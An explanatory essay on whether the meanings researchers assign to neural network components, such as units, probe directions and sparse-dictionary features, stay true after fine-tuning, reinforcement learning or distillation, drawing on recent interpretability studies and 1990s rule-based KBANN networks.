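# Whether meanings assigned to network components survive further gradient training

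## What a label on a network component claims, and what would count as its survival

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones, so nobody writes down what the parts of the finished network stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards. They pick out a part, study when it is active and what it does, and label it with a short description in ordinary language, such as "French text" or "harmful request". In an older approach, the designer builds the network from rules, so certain parts have a meaning before training begins.

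Both kinds of label describe the network at the time researchers attached them. Developers usually keep training the network afterwards, which changes its weights and may make a true label false. Measuring how often this happens requires some agreement about what the labels claimed, but researchers attach labels based on quite different tests.

### The parts that carry labels

In a language model, text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to that list. Most layers contain a block of units, also known as neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the block's calculation as

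$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers coming in, $\Delta h$ is what the block adds to it, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are offsets, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function that, in the simplest version, turns negative numbers into zero. The $i$-th number that comes out of $\sigma$ is the activation of unit $i$. Row $i$ of $W_1$ governs when the unit is active. Column $i$ of $W_2$ governs what the unit contributes once it is active. These are separate weights, and training can change one and leave the other alone.

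A label can apply to a direction as well as to a single unit. The numbers in the residual stream at one token form a vector $h$ with thousands of dimensions, and any direction $v$ in that space yields a score $v \cdot h$, a weighted sum over many coordinates. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers turned to directions partly because single units often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions, learned by an auxiliary network (a sparse autoencoder), of which a few at a time add up to an activation vector. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" is also used for plain directions and for the nodes of circuits, though the dictionary sense now dominates. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together produce some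 behaviour, often including attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Here, "component" covers units, directions, features, attention heads and circuits.

Training changes components by gradient descent. A loss $L$ measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and each step moves every trainable weight $w$ a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

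with $\eta$ a small step size. Labels do not appear in the formula.

### From a base model to its successors

The base model is the model whose components researchers labelled. It is usually a language model fresh from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A successor is any model produced by training the base model further. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics and code, and then on 50 or 100 billion tokens that taught them to handle long documents. Post-training followed in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the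 base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The institute released checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, from every stage, so anyone can examine the same component before and after further training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order of stages for a newer open model, also with checkpoints throughout.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good responses to example requests. Preference training uses judgements about which of two or more answers is better. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, distinguishes two common forms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first fits a separate model that predicts people's rankings, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the preferred and rejected answers themselves. In reinforcement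 learning more generally, the model writes its own answers, a procedure such as a checker for mathematical results scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, sort all these methods by whether the training text comes from an outside source or the model itself. Outside text can include passages that the model would rarely have produced on its own.

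Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses distilled models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning existing base models on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. If the distilled models had started from random weights instead, none of their components would be "the same" as one in the base model, and it would make no sense to ask whether a label survived.

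Low-rank adapters (LoRA) require fewer computing resources for further training. They keep the original weights fixed and train small additional matrices, whose product is added to the original weights. A unit's label can still become wrong, because these additions change the activations that reach later layers, where a unit whose own weights haven't changed may receive different input.

### Three claims behind one label

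A unit in a base model might be labelled "French text". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows real examples of single units that respond to one language in Pythia-70M, a small open model. The label could mean that the unit responds to French, that French can be read from the unit, or that the network uses the unit to process French.

Saying that the unit responds to French means that it is active on French text and inactive on everything else. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests this by comparing the inputs that activate a unit with the inputs that fit its label. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two proportions, the share of French inputs that activate the unit and the share of activating inputs that are French. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Intersection over union, a related measure, divides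 the number of inputs that are both French and activating by the number that are French, activating or both. To test survival, one repeats the comparison on the successor with the same inputs. One can also compute the correlation between the unit's old and new activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. Correlation ignores scale, so it is still 1 for a unit whose activations all shrink to a hundredth of their former size.

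Readability is a looser requirement, met if some simple classifier can separate French from other text using the component's activations. The usual classifier is a linear probe, which computes $w \cdot x + b$ from an activation vector $x$ and compares the result with a threshold. A probe could perfectly separate French from other text using a unit with activation 5 on French and 4 on everything else, yet hardly anyone would say that the unit picks out French. A unit active on both French and cookery recipes would seem to pick out French perfectly if the test set contained only French and English parliamentary speeches.

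The standard measure for probes is AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. AUC measures readability well but response badly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures by deliberately corrupting the labels, for instance by deleting half of the positive ones at random, and checking whether the score fell. AUC failed, while F1, intersection over union and correlation passed. Suppose 1% of the test texts are French and the unit separates them perfectly. If half of the "French" labels are deleted, AUC falls only from 1 to about 0.998, because the mislabeled texts are a tiny share of the negatives. Intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5.

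The strongest claim is that the network uses the unit. Testing this requires intervening on the unit, not just observing it. Ablation replaces the component's activation with a constant, either zero or its average over some set of texts, and the effect of ablation is the resulting rise in loss or change in output. Activation patching replaces the activation with the one the same component had on a different input. Huang and colleagues give the example of a unit labelled "years" and the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If the unit carries the year, swapping in its activation from a prompt about another year should change the answer accordingly.

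The effect must also be specific to what the label names. In the philosophical paper *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) points out that a map of Toronto could be used to soak up spilled milk, but it would not then be useful as a map. Similarly, if ablating the French unit damages English as much as French, the unit matters to the model, but the result is little evidence for its label. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds that a component that represents a property must also be able to misrepresent it. If the French unit became active on an Italian sentence and the model then continued in French, that would be good evidence that the model uses the unit to represent French.

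A label can accurately describe what a component responds to even when the model barely depends on that component. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) followed a German-text unit through the pretraining of Pythia-70M. By checkpoint 13, the unit separated German from English with an F1 of 0.9. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20 but by more than 10% at checkpoint 100, so the label fit the unit's response well before the model depended on it. The study also found 229 units that identified German with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on either language.

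*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read and what the model used, in an image model fine-tuned to count objects. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly but patching flipped the answer. The study tested one small model counting black rectangles, so it shows that such mismatches can occur, but not how common they are. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) had already treated this gap as a main limitation of probing.

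Post-training can open or close that gap. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether negated statements are true. Probes for the statements' truth scored at or near the maximum in every model, but several base models still answered badly. Post-training fixed their answers.

Suppose the model with the invented French unit is fine-tuned on English customer-service dialogues. Before fine-tuning, the unit's AUC for French was 0.98, and ablating it raised the loss on French by 8%. Afterwards, its activations correlate at 0.97 with the old ones, it is still active on French and little else, and its AUC is still 0.98, but ablating it raises the loss on French by only 0.1%. The unit responds to French as before, and French can still be read from it, but the rest of the network now barely uses it. In the block equation, this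 can happen if row $i$ of $W_1$ barely moved while column $i$ of $W_2$ shrank towards zero, or if the column stayed the same and later layers stopped responding to what it adds. The unit can still be used to detect French text, but switching it off would not suppress French output.

### The same component, or somewhere in the network

The fine-tuned model may still write good French even if it no longer uses the labelled unit to do so. In that case, other components produce the French, and the network still represents French even though the unit's label is no longer true. Strictly, a label survives only if it remains true of the same component. Whether the meaning exists elsewhere in the network is a separate question that requires separate tests.

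| What the label claims | It survives in the same component if | The meaning is still somewhere if |
|---|---|---|
| The component responds to X | the same component is active on X and inactive otherwise | another component is |
| X can be read from it | a frozen probe keeps its AUC | a refitted probe reaches a similar AUC |
| The network uses it to act on X | ablating it still harms the output on X, and much less on other inputs | ablating another component does so |

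A frozen probe is a classifier fitted to the base model's activations and applied unchanged to the successor's, while a refitted probe is trained afresh on the successor's activations. If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the information is still present but has moved or changed form. A refitted probe can succeed easily, though, because it may pick up little more than the words of the input, and French is easy to recognise from its words. Tsatsos therefore compares every probe with a classifier given only the text.

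How far a direction has moved is a matter of geometry. The cosine between directions $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

and rotation is the angle $\theta$ between the directions that encode the same distinction in two models. A cosine of 1 means no rotation, 0.87 means 30° and 0 means a right angle. In high dimensions 60° is closer than it sounds: two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, which puts them almost exactly at right angles. Scaling matters as well. Tsatsos found that without rescaling, a few coordinates with very large values dominate the cosine and make it unstable.

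Some papers report a different cosine, between the activation vectors that one input produces before and after training. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) finds that these vectors stay closely aligned even after substantial fine-tuning, but it also catalogues the dictionary features that fine-tuning disrupted. Overall similarity can therefore stay high despite considerable damage to individual labels.

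A sparse dictionary can be evaluated by its reconstruction error, the squared distance between an activation vector and the dictionary's approximation of it. A related measure, loss recovered, comes from running the model on the approximations, and 100% means that the model's predictions get no worse. Both measures describe the dictionary as a whole, so a dictionary could reconstruct a successor model's activations very well even if one of its features, once active on legal text, now responds to polite refusals.

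### Failures that occur without any training

Suppose 60 of 100 labels pass a test on the successor. To judge how much of the failure is due to further training, we need to know how many labels would pass if we repeated the test on the base model with no training in between. If 98 would pass, further training has invalidated more than a third of the labels, but if only 62 would, it has invalidated almost none and the labels were poor to begin with. The retest baseline is the failure rate on this repeated test.

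An unchanged network gives the same activations for the same input, apart from rounding, so if a label fails a retest on it, the failure comes from new test texts, a different judge, or a dictionary relearned from another random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) documents that relearning a dictionary this way brings back some features and not others. Huang and colleagues retested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for units of GPT-2 XL, all from the small group with the best scores on the original test. On new sentences, the labels' mean F1 was 0.56. The original test had used ten text samples per unit, five of them chosen because they activated it most strongly. In *DECODE* (2026), experts reviewed machine-written labels for dictionary features and marked some as needing revision because the examples did not fit, although the model had not changed.

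Labels based on top activations can also be wrong about most of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, report that a unit's highest activations account for only a very small part of its causal effect, and that lower activations often come from quite different inputs. For example, "French text" might describe only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly.

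A researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring labels will keep some that scored well by luck, and those will tend to score lower on the next test even if the weights have not changed. A fair comparison runs the same test on the same labels twice on the base model and once on the successor, with fresh inputs each time. To test a claim of use, the researcher should also ablate randomly chosen components, because removing almost any component from a network does some harm.

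## Why gradient descent might keep a meaning or move it

Gradient descent does not take into account the meanings assigned to components, so whether a component keeps its meaning depends on which weights further training changes, how much it changes them, and whether those changes affect what the component computes. Theorists have found reasons to expect large changes and reasons to expect small ones. The size of the model's error on the new training data when training starts explains much of the disagreement.

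### Sutton's argument that useful units change most

Sutton (1986), in *Two Problems With Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures For Networks*, argued that gradient descent mostly changes the units that are already useful, although a network learning new patterns should preferably recruit idle ones. At the time, networks with hidden units, which sit between the input and the output, had only just become trainable.

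The argument follows from the chain rule. Take a network with a single output $o = \sum_j v_j a_j$, where hidden unit $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, activation $a_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot x)$ and outgoing weight $v_j$. The gradient for the incoming weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \delta \; v_j \; \sigma'(w_j \cdot x) \; x, \qquad \delta = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o}$$

where $\delta$ is the error signal at the output and $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$. The outgoing weight multiplies the whole expression. Sutton's example has three hidden units, A, B and C, with outgoing weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. Other things being equal, one training step changes C's incoming weights ten times as much as B's and a hundred times as much as A's. C probably has a large outgoing weight because its activation proved useful earlier, so the unit with the best-established meaning is also the one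 whose incoming weights move furthest.

Sutton would have preferred the network to reduce C's outgoing weight and leave its incoming weights alone, so that C's old function could return quickly if it became useful again. A unit that detects French would then still respond to French after the network stopped using it. But the gradient for a unit's incoming weights grows with its outgoing weight $v_j$, while the gradient for $v_j$ itself, $\delta a_j$, does not. So the more the output depends on a unit, the larger the share of the change that falls on its incoming weights.

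This argument has limits, because the other factors in the formula can make the update small even when $v_j$ is large. If $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zero, its slope there is also zero, so an example on which the unit is inactive doesn't change the unit's incoming weights. A French unit that is exactly zero on English text would keep its incoming weights through fine-tuning on English, although earlier layers could still change what reaches it. And if the network already gets the new examples right, $\delta$ is close to zero and little changes anywhere.

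Sutton was also analysing plain gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If C's gradients are always ten times as large as B's, the division cancels the factor of ten. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, put Adam's usual step at about the learning rate for every weight, and its largest possible step at ten times that under default settings. Adam therefore comes close to one of Sutton's suggestions, rescaling the steps so that all weights change by the same amount. Such rescaling stops useful units from changing more than others, but making them change less takes a deliberate mechanism. For example, the optimiser in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual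 Learning* (2024) estimates how useful each weight is and blocks updates to the most useful ones.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a modern test. The researchers marked the "principal weights" in each weight matrix, which are the largest entries in a simplified, low-rank version of the matrix. Another group had already shown that disturbing these weights sharply damages a model's reasoning. Zhu and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning concentrates its changes on them, as Sutton would have predicted, while reinforcement learning mostly changes other weights. Rounding could explain part of the reinforcement learning result, because a large weight needs a larger change before its stored value moves. It is harder for rounding to explain a second experiment, in which reinforcement learning that updated only non-principal and small weights, about 70%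 of the total, closely tracked full training, while updating only the principal half worked worst. Still, a principal weight is one entry in a matrix and not a unit with a meaning, so this doesn't directly test Sutton's claim about units.

### What the outputs leave undetermined

The loss depends on the network's outputs, and many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs. The simplest case is a permutation, such as swapping units 17 and 4,000 in one layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights. The layer adds up the same contributions in a different order, so its output doesn't change. But if unit 17 was the French unit, that label now applies to unit 4,000 instead.

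Rotations are possible wherever one weight matrix follows another with no $\sigma$ in between. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, study a network of this kind, $f(x) = v^\top B x$, in which $B$ computes hidden activations and $v$ combines them into an output. For any rotation $U$,

$$(Uv)^\top (UB)\,x = v^\top B x$$

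The rotated network produces the same outputs, but each hidden coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones. Attention heads in language models contain a similar pair of matrices, which can also be rotated without changing the model's outputs.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, ask how far the outputs do determine the activations. Their analysis covers models that score each possible next token $y$ by $f(x) \cdot g(y)$, where $f(x)$ is the final activation vector and $g(y)$ is a vector belonging to the token. If two such models give identical probabilities on every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then $f(x) = A f'(x)$ for some invertible matrix $A$. A linear probe $w$ on the first model then has an exact counterpart on the second:

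$$w \cdot f(x) = w \cdot A f'(x) = (A^\top w) \cdot f'(x)$$

So identical outputs guarantee that some linear probe on the second model's final layer can do as well as $w$, but $w$ itself might not work there as a frozen probe.

Nearly identical outputs guarantee even less. The difference between two output distributions is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are the same. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even though no linear map relates their final activations. Their second model shuffles which token has which vector and moves the activations to match. As the vectors get longer, both models put almost all the probability on the same token, so their outputs converge, but activations that are close together in one model are far apart in the other. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*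 (2026) constructs a different pair, with identical activations and a KL divergence of about 0.002, but with token vectors that no linear map relates well. A probe trained on one of these models would work equally well on the other, although the activations affect the outputs through different vectors.

These pairs are constructed, and neither member was trained from the other. A successor starts from the base model's exact weights. The loss is constant along a family of output-preserving rotations, so the gradient has no component along them, and symmetry alone doesn't move plain gradient descent toward a rotated version. A permuted copy of the network is usually far away in weight space. But symmetry does mean that if something else moves a meaning off its component, the loss won't move it back. This matters particularly for concept units whose meanings the task loss never determined.

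Zhu and colleagues rotated matrices in two layers of a Qwen model, and also permuted the attention heads in one of those layers, without changing the model's outputs. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning. In the untouched layers, training changed largely the same weights as in an unmodified run, but in the two altered layers the overlap fell to chance. Training therefore depends on how the starting weights are arranged as well as on the function they compute, which is a reason to expect a successor model to inherit much of its base model's arrangement.

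### Small changes from a good starting point

The main theoretical case for survival comes from "lazy" training, a term from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Write $h(w)$ for the network's outputs as a function of its weights and $w_0$ for the starting weights. For small changes,

$$h(w) \approx h(w_0) + Dh(w_0)\,(w - w_0)$$

where $Dh$ is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights. Any network follows this approximation for the first few steps. In lazy training it does so until the end, because the weights fit the new data while barely moving. In a wide network the hidden activations then barely change either. Suppose 10,000 units each change their contribution to the output by 0.0001, all in the same direction. The output changes by 1, but it would be hard to find a unit whose label had become false. The opposite case,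 in which training substantially changes what hidden units compute, is called feature learning.

For a squared-error loss with target outputs $y^*$, training is lazy if

$$\|h(w_0) - y^*\| \; \frac{\|D^2 h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1$$

The first factor is the distance between the initial outputs and the target. The second is how quickly the derivative changes relative to its size. A pretrained model that can almost do the new task starts with a small first factor, which is a reason to expect labels to survive light fine-tuning.

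It is less clear how much real training is lazy. Chizat and colleagues found that standard image networks performed worse when forced into the lazy regime, and concluded that laziness was unlikely to explain their success. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) explains that even infinitely wide networks need not be lazy and can do better when they aren't, although some theorists had associated laziness with very wide networks. However, these results mostly concern training from random weights, which are a poor starting point.

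Fine-tuning looks more favourable to keeping a meaning. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that training was often lazy when a prompt turned the task into predicting a missing word. The model had learned to predict missing words in pretraining, so it could reuse its output layer. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that fine-tuning stays close to the linear approximation without measuring how close. Its method penalises moving away from the pretrained weights, which makes the training lazy by design. Neither result is much evidence about heavier post-training, such as DeepSeek's distillation on 800,000 samples.

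### Distortion when the output layer is new

Kumar and colleagues show how fine-tuning can damage a good representation even with infinitely small steps. (They use "features" for all hidden activations, not just the entries of a sparse dictionary.) In their network $f(x) = v^\top B x$, the gradient for the hidden layer on one example is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = -2\,(y - v^\top B x)\; v\, x^\top$$

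Like Sutton's formula, this depends on the error, the outgoing weights and the input. Kumar and colleagues focus on the input. Because of the factor $x^\top$, training changes how $B$ acts on directions that occur in the training data and leaves its action on perpendicular directions unchanged.

A small example shows how training can make a true label false. Let one hidden unit compute $a = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and let the output be $va$ with $v = 1$. The correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, so the hidden unit already weights the inputs correctly and only $v$ needs to change, from 1 to 2. Suppose $x_2$ is always zero in the training data. Gradient descent with tiny steps raises $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 2, which leaves both at about 1.41, while $b_2$ stays at 1. The network now multiplies $x_1$ by 2, as it should, but multiplies $x_2$ by 1.41 instead of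 2. Before training, the label "responds equally to $x_1$ and $x_2$" was true of the unit. Afterwards, the unit responds 41% more strongly to $x_1$, and its direction has turned by about 10°. If we had frozen the hidden unit and trained only $v$, the network would have multiplied both inputs by 2.

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction with image classifiers on ten test sets that differed from the training data. They gave each pretrained network a new output layer, then trained either the whole network or just that layer. Training the whole network gave higher average accuracy on images like the training data (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower on those ten test sets (59.3% against 66.2%).

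They also measured how far the hidden activations moved. On a dataset of animal photographs, the average distance was 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for shifted ones. Activations for the shifted images moved less, as predicted, but still 89% as far, whereas in the linear model, activations for inputs perpendicular to the training data don't move at all. Different inputs to a deep network share many directions, so a label may not be safe even if the fine-tuning data has nothing to do with it.

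The distortion was much smaller when Kumar and colleagues trained the new output layer alone before training the whole network. The distances fell to 0.0011 and 0.0009, and this method had the best average accuracy of the three on both kinds of test. A randomly initialised output layer makes large errors at first, and those errors change the hidden layers while the output layer is still learning. Language-model post-training normally keeps the existing output layer, so it should cause less of this distortion than giving the same model a new output layer to turn it into a classifier.

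### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can leave most of a model's weights unchanged, which may seem like strong evidence that the meanings of its components survive. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had stayed the same. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% had. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained directly from its base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, still had 86% of its weights unchanged.

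Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a weight changes only if the update is larger than roughly 1/256 of its value. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small updates can accumulate. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, 0.000003, a weight of 0.01 would need about 13 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changed. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% showed no change after rounding. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training with 32-bit numbers and found that performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared.

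The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, so a weight could double from 0.000005 and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance proportional to the size of the weight and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The gap between the two training methods is still large, but the range for reinforcement learning is much wider than in the original count.

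Even if 80% of weights really were unchanged, that would be little evidence about whether labels still hold. A unit with 4,096 incoming weights would still have about 820 changed ones if the changes were evenly spread, and Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar share of changes in nearly every weight matrix. The size of the changes is more informative. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely rotated the main directions of the weight matrices, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them substantially more. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, activations in reinforcement-learning checkpoints had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models.

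Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training text. Even supervised fine-tuning left about 90% of a model's weights unchanged when it used correct answers the model had written itself, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. This may be because a model's own text consists largely of tokens to which it gave a high probability, and these produce smaller gradients. In next-token prediction, the gradient for the target token's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token, so it is −0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and −0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. But learning rates may instead explain the difference. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that reinforcement learning typically uses lower rates than supervised fine-tuning, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments most of the sparsity in the weight changes disappeared at a higher rate.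 Mukherjee and colleagues relied partly on public checkpoints whose training settings were not all available, so their comparison can't fully separate the effect of the text from that of the learning rate.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that forgetting depended more on the source of the training data than on the algorithm. Reinforcement learning preserved old skills better than supervised fine-tuning at the same performance on the new task. But in a small image experiment, supervised training preserved them even better when its labels were the correct ones closest to the model's existing output distribution. The KL divergence from the base model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change. This suggests that a model with a small KL divergence will keep its skills, but not necessarily the meanings assigned to its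 components, because Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence is compatible with very different activations.

### What a fixed reader loses

In a simple case, we can calculate how much worse a frozen probe becomes if further training moves a representation. Suppose the activations for positive and negative examples form two Gaussian clouds, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and their centres $d'\sigma$ apart. The probe's weight vector $w$ has length 1 and points from one centre to the other.

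Pick one positive and one negative example at random. The difference between their scores has mean $d'\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, since the variances of the two scores add. AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

If training rotates the line between the centres by an angle $t$, without changing its length or the shape of the clouds, the frozen probe measures only the part of the separation along $w$, which is $d' \cos t$. The clouds are round, so the spread of the scores is still $\sigma$, and the new AUC is $\Phi(d' \cos t / \sqrt{2})$. An AUC of 0.92 corresponds to $d' \approx 1.99$. A rotation of 30° reduces the measured separation to 1.72 and the AUC to about 0.89.

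| Rotation | Share of separation kept | AUC of the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.92 |
| 15° | 97% | 0.91 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.89 |
| 45° | 71% | 0.84 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.76 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 |

A refitted probe would score 0.92 in every row. The frozen probe tolerates moderate rotation because the cosine falls slowly at first. Real activations don't form round clouds, and training can change the distance between the centres. An increase of about 15% in that distance would fully offset a 30° rotation. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17° to 35° in language models, and probes on distilled models kept more of the separation than the cosine predicts.

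AUC depends only on how the scores are ordered, whereas a working detector also needs a threshold. Let $d' = 2$ and put the threshold halfway between the two centres. The average positive example then scores one standard deviation above the threshold, so the detector catches $\Phi(1) = 84\%$ of positives and wrongly flags 16% of negatives. If further training lowers every score by one standard deviation, the order stays the same and so does the AUC, at 0.92. But the average positive example now scores exactly at the threshold, so the detector catches only 50% of positives and flags 2% of negatives. A shift of the same size in the other direction would raise detections to 98% and false alarms to 50%. Adding a constant vector $c$ to all activations could cause such a shift, since it moves every score by $w \cdot c$.

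Rotation can also produce such a shift. Suppose the midpoint between the clouds lies ten standard deviations from the origin, at right angles to $w$. If training rotates all the activations by 10° about the origin, in the plane containing $w$ and the midpoint, the probe keeps 98% of the separation and its AUC stays at 0.92. But the midpoint's score moves by $10 \sin 10° \approx 1.7$ standard deviations. If the score falls, detections drop from 84% to about 23%.

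Thresholds can also fail without further training. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, but with the same base models and probes, the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. To tell whether further training caused a drop in detections, researchers therefore need to test the base model on the same prompts as its successor.

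## Networks built from rules: the theory-refinement experiments of the 1990s

Around 1990, Geoffrey Towell, Jude Shavlik and their colleagues at the University of Wisconsin began to build neural networks from written rules and then train them by gradient descent. Their method, KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), contributed to theory refinement, a field that used examples to correct experts' roughly correct rules. The group also wanted to extract the corrected rules from the trained network under their old names. That works only if each unit still means roughly what it meant before training, so they had to take a position on whether units keep their meanings.

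The KBANN program sets a network's initial weights so that each unit is active exactly when its rule applies. Each rule therefore describes its unit accurately before training, even if it is wrong about the biology. Labels that people attach to a finished network can be wrong from the start, as the retests of GPT-4's descriptions showed, but in a KBANN network any later mismatch between a rule and its unit comes from training.

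### From rules to units

KBANN starts from a domain theory, a set of if-then rules about some subject. One of the group's two main test cases concerned promoters, short stretches of DNA where an enzyme binds to begin reading a gene. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) lists 14 rules for recognising them. A sequence is a promoter if it has the right contact and the right conformation. The right contact requires both a "minus-35" site and a "minus-10" site, named for their distance from the point where reading begins. Each site has four alternative patterns of DNA letters, such as CTTGAC. Conformation, which concerns the twist of the double helix, has another four.

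The program turns such rules into a network in seven steps. When several rules lead to the same conclusion, it first rewrites them so that each gets its own unit. Otherwise half the conditions of one rule and half of another's could together activate the conclusion. It then creates a unit for every conclusion and a link for every condition, and sets the weights and biases. After numbering the layers, it adds extra hidden units if the user asked for them, and input units for any facts that no rule mentions but an expert considers relevant. It links every unit to all the units in the layer below, giving the new links a weight of zero. Finally, it adds a tiny random number to every weight and bias. The finished network gives the same answers as the rules, and the weak links allow training to add conditions that the experts left out.

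Inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. A unit's activation is

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sum_j w_j a_j \,-\, \theta)}}$$

where $a_j$ are the activations of the units below, $w_j$ are the weights on the links from them, and $\theta$ is the bias, a threshold that the weighted sum has to exceed. KBANN usually gives each link that comes from a rule a weight of 4, or −4 if the condition has to be false. A unit that requires all of its $P$ positive conditions gets a bias of $4(P - \tfrac{1}{2})$. A unit that requires only one of its conditions gets a bias of 2.

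### From "and" to "or"

For the rule "A if B and C", the unit for A has two links, each with a weight of 4, and a bias of 4 × 1½ = 6. Suppose training lowers the bias to 2 and leaves both weights unchanged.

| True inputs | Weighted sum | Activation with bias 6 | Activation with bias 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| B or C alone | 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Both | 8 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

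With a bias of 6, the unit is active only if both inputs are true, but with a bias of 2, either is enough. The unit now computes "B or C", although the network diagram still labels it A and its links and weights are unchanged. Training pushes the bias down whenever the right answer requires A on examples where only B or only C is true.

Some of the usual measures would not show the change. The incoming weights have not rotated. The unit is still most active when B and C are both true, so its AUC for "B and C" is 1 before and after. But its F1 score drops from 1 to 0.5 if the four combinations of B and C are equally common and activations above 0.5 count as active, because the unit is now active for three combinations and only one of them fits the label.

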